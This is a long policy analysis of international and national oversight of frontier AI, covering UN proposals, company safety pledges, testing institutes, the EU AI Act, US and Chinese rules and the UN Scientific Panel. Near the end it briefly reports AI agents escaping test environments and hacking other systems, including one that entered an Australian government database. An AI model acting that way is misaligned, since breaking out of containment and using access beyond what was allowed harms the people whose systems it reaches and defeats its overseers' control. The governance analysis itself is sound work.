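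The politics also differ, because inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty check the states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers shared an interest in stopping other states from acquiring them, and the treaty exempts their own arsenals from inspection. An AI agency, by contrast, would have to start with the leading American and Chinese companies. The High-level Advisory Body added that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and that AI weapons would be neither. That applies to the misuse of a finished model, but not to the training of a new frontier model. The nuclear comparison therefore supports international checks on large training runs much better than checks on what happens to a model afterwards.

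### A UN role without inspectors

Hausenloy and Dennis concluded in September 2023 that the UN should build norms and consensus on foundation models and, for now, leave technical regulation to others. They had reviewed four institutions that people wanted to copy.

They liked the IAEA's verification methods but doubted that it could keep up with AI. Its coordinated research projects take one to two years at best, and only a few dozen leading experts were evaluating AI models at the time. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had inspired proposals for joint safety research and for a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on frontier AI. But CERN never stopped anyone else from building an accelerator, and AI companies have little reason to pool profitable work. ICAO respects national sovereignty, which powerful states like, but it mostly regulates aircraft that engineers already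 understand, while much of the risk from frontier AI arises during research. They found a panel like the IPCC the most promising first step because it would be cheap and credible in China and developing countries, although AI companies might not give it the data it needs.

The proposed agenda for the UN itself drew on a framework from the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. It treated society's capacity to benefit from AI without disaster as a shared resource. The UN would hold consultations in every region on how much risk is acceptable, and have a draft Universal Declaration on AI ready for a UN summit in September 2024. It would also press for a halt to the publication of frontier models' weights until states agreed on how to manage the risks, and mediate disputes between developers and regulators.

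They argued that a developer who slows down alone will be overtaken and that only binding oversight can solve this problem, yet the declaration they proposed would not bind anyone. They recognized this gap and hoped that, after years of building trust and capacity, all 193 UN members would sign a framework with strict safety requirements and audits. But they did not say what should trigger the move from norms to binding rules.

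### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would have the power to certify states but not to punish them. It would work like this:

1. The IAIO writes minimum safety standards together with national regulators and industry.
2. Each state puts the standards into law through a licensing system. Developers need a licence to train or release a model above a certain size, for example 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). AI firms and large data centres, for example those with more than 1,000 specialised chips, need licences as well.
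3. The IAIO audits the state. It checks that the law meets the standards and that the regulator is able to enforce it.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified state went into making them.
5. Certified states can also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to uncertified ones.
6. After a transition period, the IAIO certifies only states that have written these trade bans into their own law.

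The two example thresholds are roughly consistent. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, a realistic speed for the best chips of 2023, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Data centres would have to report customers who train frontier models and refuse service to unlicensed firms. The licence would apply from the start of development, so keeping a model for internal use would not exempt a company.

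The sixth step makes punishment automatic, and governments would need to act together to avoid it. Normally, governments have to find the political will to punish a state that breaks an agreement, and each would rather leave the task to others. Aviation already works partly this way, since the United States, the European Union and China all have rules that link access to their markets to ICAO standards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, puts pressure on states through public lists, without a treaty behind it. Trager and colleagues thought the IAIO would not need a treaty either.

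The design also protects trade secrets better than an AI version of the IAEA would, because each country's own regulator would inspect its companies. Small states without a regulator could ask the IAIO to inspect theirs. Some secrets could still leak through the standards. For example, if a company found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, the threshold should drop from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations, but telling the IAIO why would reveal the discovery to rivals.

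Enforcement depends on the states with the largest markets taking part. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that if a key state left, others might follow until the strong version of the agreement collapsed. If the United States or China never joined, the certified states would have to stop buying many American or Chinese products, and few governments could afford that. The import ban would also be hard to apply to software, which doesn't pass through customs, and AI now contributes to so many products that the ban could cover most trade. The system would not cover AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

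*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) developed the idea further, with access to advanced chips as the main incentive. An agency would monitor national regimes, and states without a certified regime could not import the chips. A partnership between the United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training runs. The paper estimated that building such institutions might take years or decades.

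### Four institutions for four jobs

Ho and colleagues, who included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, listed the tasks that might need international work and grouped them under four possible institutions. They did not choose a single institutional model.

| Institution | Main task | Precedents | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | IPCC | Thin research on advanced AI, political pressure |
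| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, IAEA, FATF | Slow standard-setting, reluctant states, unclear scope |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Build or buy advanced AI and share access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spread of dangerous abilities, poor infrastructure in many countries |
| AI Safety Project | Do safety research on a large scale | CERN | Companies' reluctance to share models, loss of safety staff at the laboratories |

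They described a range of monitoring options. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An organisation could audit national regulators, as ICAO does, or look for large data centres and inspect them. More intrusive methods are harder to get agreement on. In 2023 no international body monitored compliance at the frontier. The only international controls on AI inputs that they identified were the restrictions that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had placed on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

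States could set up some of these institutions without the others. A commission, for example, needs no inspectors. But Ho and colleagues warned that it would have little research to review, whereas a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers. The Collaborative could help the Governance Organization by offering access to safe AI to countries that accept rules, a bargain similar to the IAEA's. This makes the scheme more attractive to countries without frontier developers, but it offers little to the United States, which already has the technology.

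### Why the Advisory Body did not propose an agency

The board that Guterres had promised became the High-level Advisory Body. Its terms of reference allowed it to recommend in detail the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency. The members came from governments, universities, civil society and companies, and served in a personal capacity. James Manyika of Google co-chaired the body, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was a member.

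After consulting hundreds of experts, the High-level Advisory Body decided in September 2024 not to recommend an agency. It wrote that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and governments were reluctant to create an expensive new organisation. The body wanted proposals that states could carry out within a year.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, made seven recommendations. It called for the UN to set up a scientific panel and hold a policy dialogue twice a year. An exchange would coordinate AI standards, a network of training centres and a global fund would help poorer countries, and a framework would set common principles for training data. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support this work. None of these bodies would have the power to inspect a developer.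 Governments could voluntarily share reports of serious AI incidents through the dialogue.

The High-level Advisory Body left open the option of creating an agency later. It suggested that states might reconsider if developers were likely to build systems that nobody could control or contain, if someone deployed systems that could not be traced to a person, company or state, or if AI showed signs of superintelligence. An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses. These warning signs are sensible but would appear late, and the body also noted that AI is so fast and opaque that a response might come too late if the world waited for a threat to emerge. It proposed that the scientific panel commission research on the question and that experts monitor developments, and it left any decision to member states.

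### What states adopted

On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, without a vote. The United States drafted it and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution covers non-military AI systems from design to retirement and encourages governments to promote testing and risk reduction before systems are used. It therefore applies to frontier models, but its provisions are all recommendations, and it created no body to follow up on them.

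China led resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July, also without a vote. It deals with capacity-building, meaning help for developing countries with skills, infrastructure and technology. It also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, a phrase that fits China's complaints about American chip controls. The United States and China could support each other's resolutions, and did, because neither text restricted AI developers or gave the UN access to them.

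World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, as part of a wider package at the Summit of the Future in New York. In its section on AI, governments committed to creating an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, both within the UN. They left the details to negotiations that ended eleven months later with resolution 79/325. The dialogue would take place alongside existing UN meetings.

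Most of the other proposals shrank, and the fund is the clearest example. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, reported that the Advisory Body had suggested $10 billion in start-up money in March 2024, and that a draft of the Compact in April mentioned $100 million. In the final text, states only asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing. They also asked standards organisations to work together, and requested a proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's work on digital technology in general, whereas the Advisory Body had wanted an office for AI.

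### Why no agency followed

The American government opposed new UN institutions, even ones without powers. In a confidential paper sent to other governments in spring 2024 and quoted by Lynch, it wrote that "any proposals for new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms are premature". American officials first wanted to see where existing agencies fell short. They suggested, for instance, that the UN's food agency could study AI and food security. They also doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus, and warned other states not to read resolution 78/265 as a call for new UN functions.

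China took the opposite position on the UN's role, but not necessarily on inspections. A Chinese diplomat said in April 2024 that "the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance", and added that the process should respect national sovereignty and rest on consensus. A consensus rule would give China a veto over any inspection of its own companies. Neither government was offering to let inspectors into its country's laboratories.

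The wish to protect a technical lead probably played a part, although the evidence is indirect. The passages Lynch quoted from the American paper do not mention it. Trager and colleagues expected governments to worry that rivals would use an international monitor to study their best companies. Hausenloy and Dennis thought the United States would prefer to build up its own regulators first. An inspection agency would have required the leading states to give up some secrecy, and the countries behind them had more to gain from such an agency.

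Many developing countries cared more about getting AI than about restraining those who build it. The High-level Advisory Body found that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. A fund or a training programme would help such a country's government immediately, while the benefit of inspections in California is hard to see. Hausenloy and Dennis argued, by contrast, that developing countries have good reason to favour caution because they share the risks without getting most of the profits. But the text that states negotiated specifically for these countries in 2024 was about access.

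The UN's capacity was another problem. Hausenloy and Dennis cited research finding that only 2 per cent of UN agendas between 1980 and 2015 concerned science and technology. An inspectorate would have had to compete with AI companies for very few specialists. UN officials also disagreed with one another. According to Lynch's diplomatic sources, the ITU and UNESCO argued that they already did much of what the Secretary-General's technology envoy was proposing.

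Finally, there was no agreement on how dangerous AI was. At the Security Council debate in 2023, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, said that states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it threatened human existence. But experts disagreed about whether it did, and no international body was responsible for deciding what evidence was credible. Ho and colleagues had expected this difficulty, and thought a commission of experts could help make action possible.

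Of these causes, American opposition mattered most. The UN could have hired experts and set up a fund for poorer countries, but an inspection agency without the United States would have had few frontier developers to inspect. Within five months of the confidential paper, the American government did accept a panel and a dialogue, neither of which can require companies to do anything.

### Whether waiting was right

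Hausenloy and Dennis gave practical reasons for restraint. Without agreed tests or a way to enforce them, a new agency would have had no clear job. It could have drawn attention and scarce experts away from national regulators, and if it had claimed powers it could not use, the leading companies and governments might have stopped taking the UN seriously. They expected AI governance to grow into what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that handle different tasks. The climate regime developed this way.

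The High-level Advisory Body also preferred a network. It cited FATF and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, as bodies that work without a treaty of their own. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Lynch that decentralised governance suits the internet better, and was uneasy about attempts to concentrate functions in the Secretary-General's office. Separate institutions can also move at different speeds, so a few countries with frontier developers could agree on testing without waiting for all 193 UN member states to sign, while the UN worked on access.

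These arguments are good reasons not to have opened an inspectorate in 2024, but less convincing reasons not to have started designing one. The IAEA opened more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it, so states that wait for clear evidence before they begin may go years without an agency they know they need. Trager and colleagues had suggested a way around this, in which governments could agree on an organisation's structure within six months of a summit and write the safety standards later, when they knew more. That would have let governments settle membership, voting and the protection of secrets in advance.

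A network also gives governments a choice of forums. Hausenloy and Dennis themselves noted that states often choose the one that suits them and avoid compromise. FATF can rely on a network because banks in most countries need access to the main financial centres, and a bad rating threatens that access. A frontier developer in one of the two largest AI powers is much less exposed to such pressure.

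The Advisory Body's warning signs could have reduced the risk of waiting to create an agency if governments had adopted them. But the Compact included the scientific panel and not the warning signs, so no state would have to reconsider creating an agency even if the panel found that developers were about to lose control of a system.

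## Where oversight of frontier models was built instead, 2023 to 2026

From November 2023, governments that wanted to act on frontier models mostly did so outside the UN. They held summits, collected pledges from companies and linked their national testing institutes. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, wrote a code of conduct, and the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, publishes companies' reports on it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, negotiated a treaty. In 2026 China founded an international AI organisation and agreed with the United States on a channel for AI incidents.

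| Arrangement | Who belongs | What it expects of frontier developers | Does it bind? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023 to 2026 | 28 countries and the EU at the first summit, over 80 countries at the latest | General responsibility for safety | No | Nobody |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Set limits on risk, publish a plan, hold back models that exceed the limits | No | The companies themselves |
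| Network of testing institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Nothing directly | No | Each institute, where a developer gives it access |
| G7 code (2023) and OECD reporting (2025) | Companies that volunteer | Manage risks and answer a public questionnaire | No | Nobody verifies the answers |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify, and the EU if it does | Nothing directly, but governments must address risks from companies | Yes, for those that ratify | National oversight bodies |
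| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | At least 34 signatory states | No announced requirement | A treaty among states | No announced inspection role |
| US–China understanding, 2026 | Two governments | Nothing directly | No | Nobody |

### Summits and company pledges

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, the participating governments, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that its developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The declaration does not require models to pass any test. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, not including China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release.

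At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made more specific promises by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and to publish a plan for staying below that level. Each also promised to assess its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If a company cannot bring a model's risk below its own limit, it has promised not to develop or deploy that model.

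The last promise covers development, so it applies before release and during internal deployment. But each company sets its own limit, can change it, and decides whether a model has reached it. Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that gives "substantial" help to someone making a pathogen. If its tests show that a new model gives some help, the company alone decides whether that help is substantial.

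Outsiders can do little if they suspect a company of breaking the Seoul commitments, as an early dispute showed. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of a breach because Google had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March without a safety report and published one only weeks later. The parliamentarians had no procedure to invoke, so they made the accusation in an open letter. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments. Some important developers never signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, joined other Chinese companies in signing a domestic safety pledge instead.

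Later summits included more participants and focused less on dangerous models. About sixty countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in Delhi, both were among the more than 80 countries that endorsed a declaration. The companies' new pledges in Delhi were to share aggregated data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These pledges are useful but don't limit what models a company may train.

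### A testing network without its own access

The government institutes that test frontier models work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The group began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, at which Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

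In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. Under the guidance, evaluators should first define what a test is for and choose benchmarks to match. They should then record the settings they ran the model with and how they scored its answers, keep logs, and work systematically to draw out the model's best performance. Such details can greatly change a result. If one institute gives a model one attempt at a hacking task and another gives it fifty, they may reach opposite conclusions about the model.

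Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about methods, while withholding details of biological, chemical and cyber tests that could help attackers or leak into a model's training data. France's institute wrote about what to test when time, computing power and access are limited, and advised evaluators to begin by asking what decision their result would change.

Membership in the network does not give an institute access to models. The first joint exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download, so the testers needed no permission. The British and American institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that autumn under voluntary agreements with the two companies. An institute can therefore examine an unreleased model, including one that a company uses only internally, if the company agrees.

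China signed the Bletchley Declaration but does not belong to the network. The American institute is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced in February that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026). That is normal for a national agency, but it means that the network is a forum for national testers and could not easily become an independent inspectorate.

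### The G7 code and the OECD's questionnaire

The G7 published its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The code lists eleven actions, including testing throughout a model's life, reporting incidents, protecting weights against theft and publishing what a model can and cannot do. It is voluntary and applies to developers wherever they are based.

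In February 2025 the OECD added a way for companies to report on how they apply the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers. A company fills in a questionnaire on subjects such as how it identifies risks, secures its models and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had published reports by that April. Since they all answer the same questions, a reader can compare their methods or notice a vague answer. The OECD does not check the answers against what happens inside the company, so a developer that wanted to hide a dangerous internal model could leave it out.

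### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It was the first treaty on AI and human rights meant to bind states, and countries outside Europe can join. It enters into force after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified the convention, so it has no duty to apply it.

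Even a state that ratifies the convention has wide discretion in how it regulates companies. Under Article 3, governments must apply the convention's principles, such as transparency and accountability, to their own use of AI and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state must address the risks but may choose between applying those principles and taking "other appropriate measures", and it declares its choice when it joins. A ratifying state could therefore regulate its frontier developers through general consumer law.

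Article 3 also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most training runs would fall under that exemption. Internal deployment is harder to classify, because the company is using the model but nobody outside it can. A state that wanted to act could argue that such a model is already available for use, or that a test which reaches other people's computers interferes with their rights. The convention leaves that judgement to each state. Each party must have a domestic oversight body and report to a conference of the parties, but the conference has no inspectors.

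### China's organisation in Shanghai

China instead founded an international organisation with its own treaty, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. A report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent organisation that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is not a UN body, although Guterres attended the signing.

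Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counted 12 Asian and 10 African countries among the founders. The founders also include Russia, Belarus and Serbia in Europe, and Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela in Latin America. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

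Under the agreement, WAICO should promote cooperation on AI and keep the technology beneficial, safe and fair. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional communications body of former Soviet states, also lists wider access to AI technologies and services. None of these announced aims requires a right to inspect a laboratory. Members could give the organisation that right later, and China has frontier developers it could inspect. But China, as host and founder, would have to be the first government to accept inspectors, while American companies would remain outside the organisation.

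For many members, access is probably the main attraction. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South at the opening of the World AI Conference the next day. Guterres told the same audience that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO offers seats to countries that the G7 and the OECD leave out, but it is still unclear what their representatives will be able to decide about a frontier model.

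### The US–China understanding

The only arrangement between the two main host states devoted to AI incidents began with a proposal that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. That probably made agreement easier, since the chip dispute has lasted for years and an alert system does not depend on resolving it.

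Trump and Xi agreed to the idea at the White House four days later. The published commitment is a few sentences in separate statements by the two governments. In the American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese State Council's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but uses "AI" in place of "Super Intelligence" and "SI".

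Neither text defines an incident, which could mean an AI agent entering a foreign network, the theft of model weights, or only something on the scale of a military emergency. Public statements also left open who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more precise. The two countries promised to notify each other immediately of certain events that could start a nuclear war, including the detection of unidentified objects by missile warning systems.

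The channel also depends on what each government knows. The US government can't warn the Chinese government about an accident in an American laboratory unless the company reports it, and the understanding doesn't require companies to report accidents. The Chinese government faces the same problem with its own developers.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described plans that came closer to oversight. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would be an advance because China is outside the testing network, but each country would still test its own models and decide how much of the results to share with the other.

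Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not restrict how companies train AI. In the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), Joris de Mooij fairly called the September deal "narrow", but the two governments have at least acknowledged that an accident in one country can concern the other.

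### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

Membership of these arrangements has been very uneven. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the High-level Advisory Body compared seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, the negotiations on the Council of Europe's convention and the Bletchley Declaration. Only the seven members of the G7 took part in all of them, and 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, took part in none.

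The count is out of date, partly because of WAICO. Laos, Togo, Brunei and Sudan were party to none of the seven initiatives but have now signed the Shanghai agreement. Countries that had missed the earlier summits also joined the Delhi declaration. But if WAICO were added to the list of initiatives, probably no country would belong to all of them, because no G7 country was among WAICO's founders.

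The Advisory Body's figures measure participation, which is a poor guide to influence. A country can sign several declarations without gaining the right to see any test results. Even the seven countries that took part in every initiative had no collective power to stop a training run. The United States could act against a developer because the company was on its territory, and G7 membership did not add to that power.

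### What the EU can do

Governments and the EU hold the powers that bind companies, and the EU's are the most detailed. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Training a model with that many operations would take 10,000 of the best chips of 2023 about a month, at the speed assumed for the IAIO's thresholds. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

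The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). For an evaluation, it can demand access to the model through the developer's software interface or access to the source code, and it may appoint outside experts.

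These powers reach American and Chinese developers because those developers want European customers. A developer can escape most of the duties for a particular model by not offering it in the EU. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld an image-processing version of Llama from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A company that withholds its main model gives up substantial revenue, but a model meant for internal use has no European sales to lose.

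Planned EU investigations may soon test how the law applies to unreleased models. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

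The AI Act offers arguments for both the companies and the Commission. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it reaches the market, which favours the companies if the agents ran on unreleased models. However, Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to deal with systemic risks that may come from the models' "development" as well as their sale and use. The Commission would have a good case if the agents ran on a model already on sale in Europe, but the exemption looks stronger if the model had never been released.

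### What the United States and China can do

American federal policy relies on companies giving the government access voluntarily, backed by the threat that it will use its other powers. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal outlet Lawfare, describes this arrangement as licensing in practice.

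The June order is the clearest case so far of a government stopping a frontier model, but it also shows the limits of export law. That law covers transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals, so it works well against a product sold worldwide. It may also restrict foreign employees' access to controlled technology inside the United States. But it isn't designed for deciding whether a company should train a model, or whether American staff may use that model to build the next one.

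The voluntary commitments in the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 could reach further inside companies' laboratories. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The standards could cover internal deployment, but they would not be legally binding.

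The firmest American rule on the internal use of models is a law in California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their own assessments of these internal risks, normally every three months. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives it no general power to test the models itself.

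China's main rules, in force since August 2023, apply when a company offers generative AI to the public. The company must meet requirements on training data and content. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register with the authorities. Officials can inspect a provider and make it explain its training data and algorithms. The rules do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so most internal deployment is exempt.

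On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). If those standards become compulsory and apply to training, China would have more direct power over unreleased models than the US federal government has shown so far.

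| Authority | Before release | During internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Receives notice of very large models, and its remaining powers depend largely on the European market | Weak where use is purely internal and affects nobody's rights in the EU |
| US federal government | Can seek early access, and can threaten export controls | No general power to inspect or stop it |
| California | Requires a published safety plan and a report when a new model comes out | Requires summaries of the developer's own risk assessments |
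| China | Can refuse to register a public service | Little under the 2023 measures, possibly more under the planned law |

### Whether host-state law is enough

Many people conclude that the states where frontier developers work can oversee them without an international body. This argument has much in its favour. There are few such states, and they control the buildings, the power supply and the companies' legal existence. They can also act quickly. The Commerce Department took two models off the market in June without waiting for a treaty, a scientific panel or another government's consent. Even a treaty would require the host states to pass their own laws.

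The host country also has reason to protect itself. If a company lost control of a model, or a customer used one to release a pathogen, the host could be among the first to suffer. A government that understood the danger would want to prevent it whether or not other countries asked. For risks of this kind, strong laws in both the United States and China could achieve most of what an international agency is meant to do.

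Neither country has such a law yet, and competition makes one harder to pass. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, ChinaTechNews.com reported. After Shenzhen, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. A government that thinks this way will hesitate to slow its own companies unless it knows the other government is doing the same. Host-state law provides no way to check, because an American inspector has no right to enter a Chinese data centre.

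Governments can also revoke national rules quickly. In October 2023 Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests. The duty applied before release, so it filled part of the gap that the table shows. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. States can leave treaties too, but withdrawal is visible to other governments and usually requires notice.

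Secrecy is another problem for everyone outside the host state. By early November 2026 the Trump administration was refusing to release information on its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, a minister in Nairobi or Brasília cannot tell whether the framework is rigorous, and so cannot decide whether a model that passed it is safe enough for a hospital or tax office.

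Host-state law is therefore necessary, and it could be enough against dangers that the host recognises and shares. It protects poorly against harm that falls mainly abroad, because the people affected don't vote in the host state. It is also weak where each host avoids regulating for fear that the other won't regulate.

### What a country without a frontier developer can do

Such a country still controls its own market. Italy's data protection authority showed this in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and the company blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a check on users' ages. But the authority was enforcing privacy law on a product already released, and it learned little about whether the underlying model had dangerous abilities.

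A government can also set conditions when it buys AI for its own offices, and ask to see test results before it signs. A large buyer, or several small ones acting together, may get those results. The EU is the strongest example of joint action, since most of its members host no frontier developer and could not have imposed the AI Act's duties alone. Kenya has instead joined the testing network, where it can help shape the methods that testers in richer countries use.

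Some countries have leverage through hardware. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and can restrict their export. A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre can regulate what happens inside it. If an American developer trained a model in Norway, for example, the Norwegian parliament could require it to report the run or admit inspectors. The developer might then build its next data centre elsewhere, so this leverage is strongest where electricity is cheap and suitable sites are scarce.

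Outside its territory, the country depends on other people's decisions. It cannot inspect a training run in California or Hangzhou, or find out which models a company is using internally. Unless its law applies to the developer, it cannot require prompt notice of an accident, even if an agent has entered one of its government's databases, as happened in Australia.

A country also cannot count on keeping a foreign model that its businesses and public services rely on. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June, customers abroad lost access to both models under an order that their own governments had no part in.

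## The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, 2025 to 2026

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly carried out the two commitments on AI governance that world leaders had made in the Global Digital Compact. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss policy. The resolution's twelve numbered paragraphs determine almost everything the two bodies can do about frontier models.

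### The twelve paragraphs

Paragraph 1 creates a panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Their task is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add thematic briefs when they see a need. They may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, can update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.

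Two of these phrases limit the Panel most. The Panel works from existing research, so its task does not include testing models. Its reports are also non-prescriptive, so it can explain how a licensing system for large training runs would work and how strong the evidence for one is, but it cannot recommend that governments adopt it.

Paragraphs 2 and 3 of the resolution cover how members are chosen. The Secretary-General runs an open call and proposes a list of 40, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. UN staff cannot serve, but employees of AI companies can. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish them.

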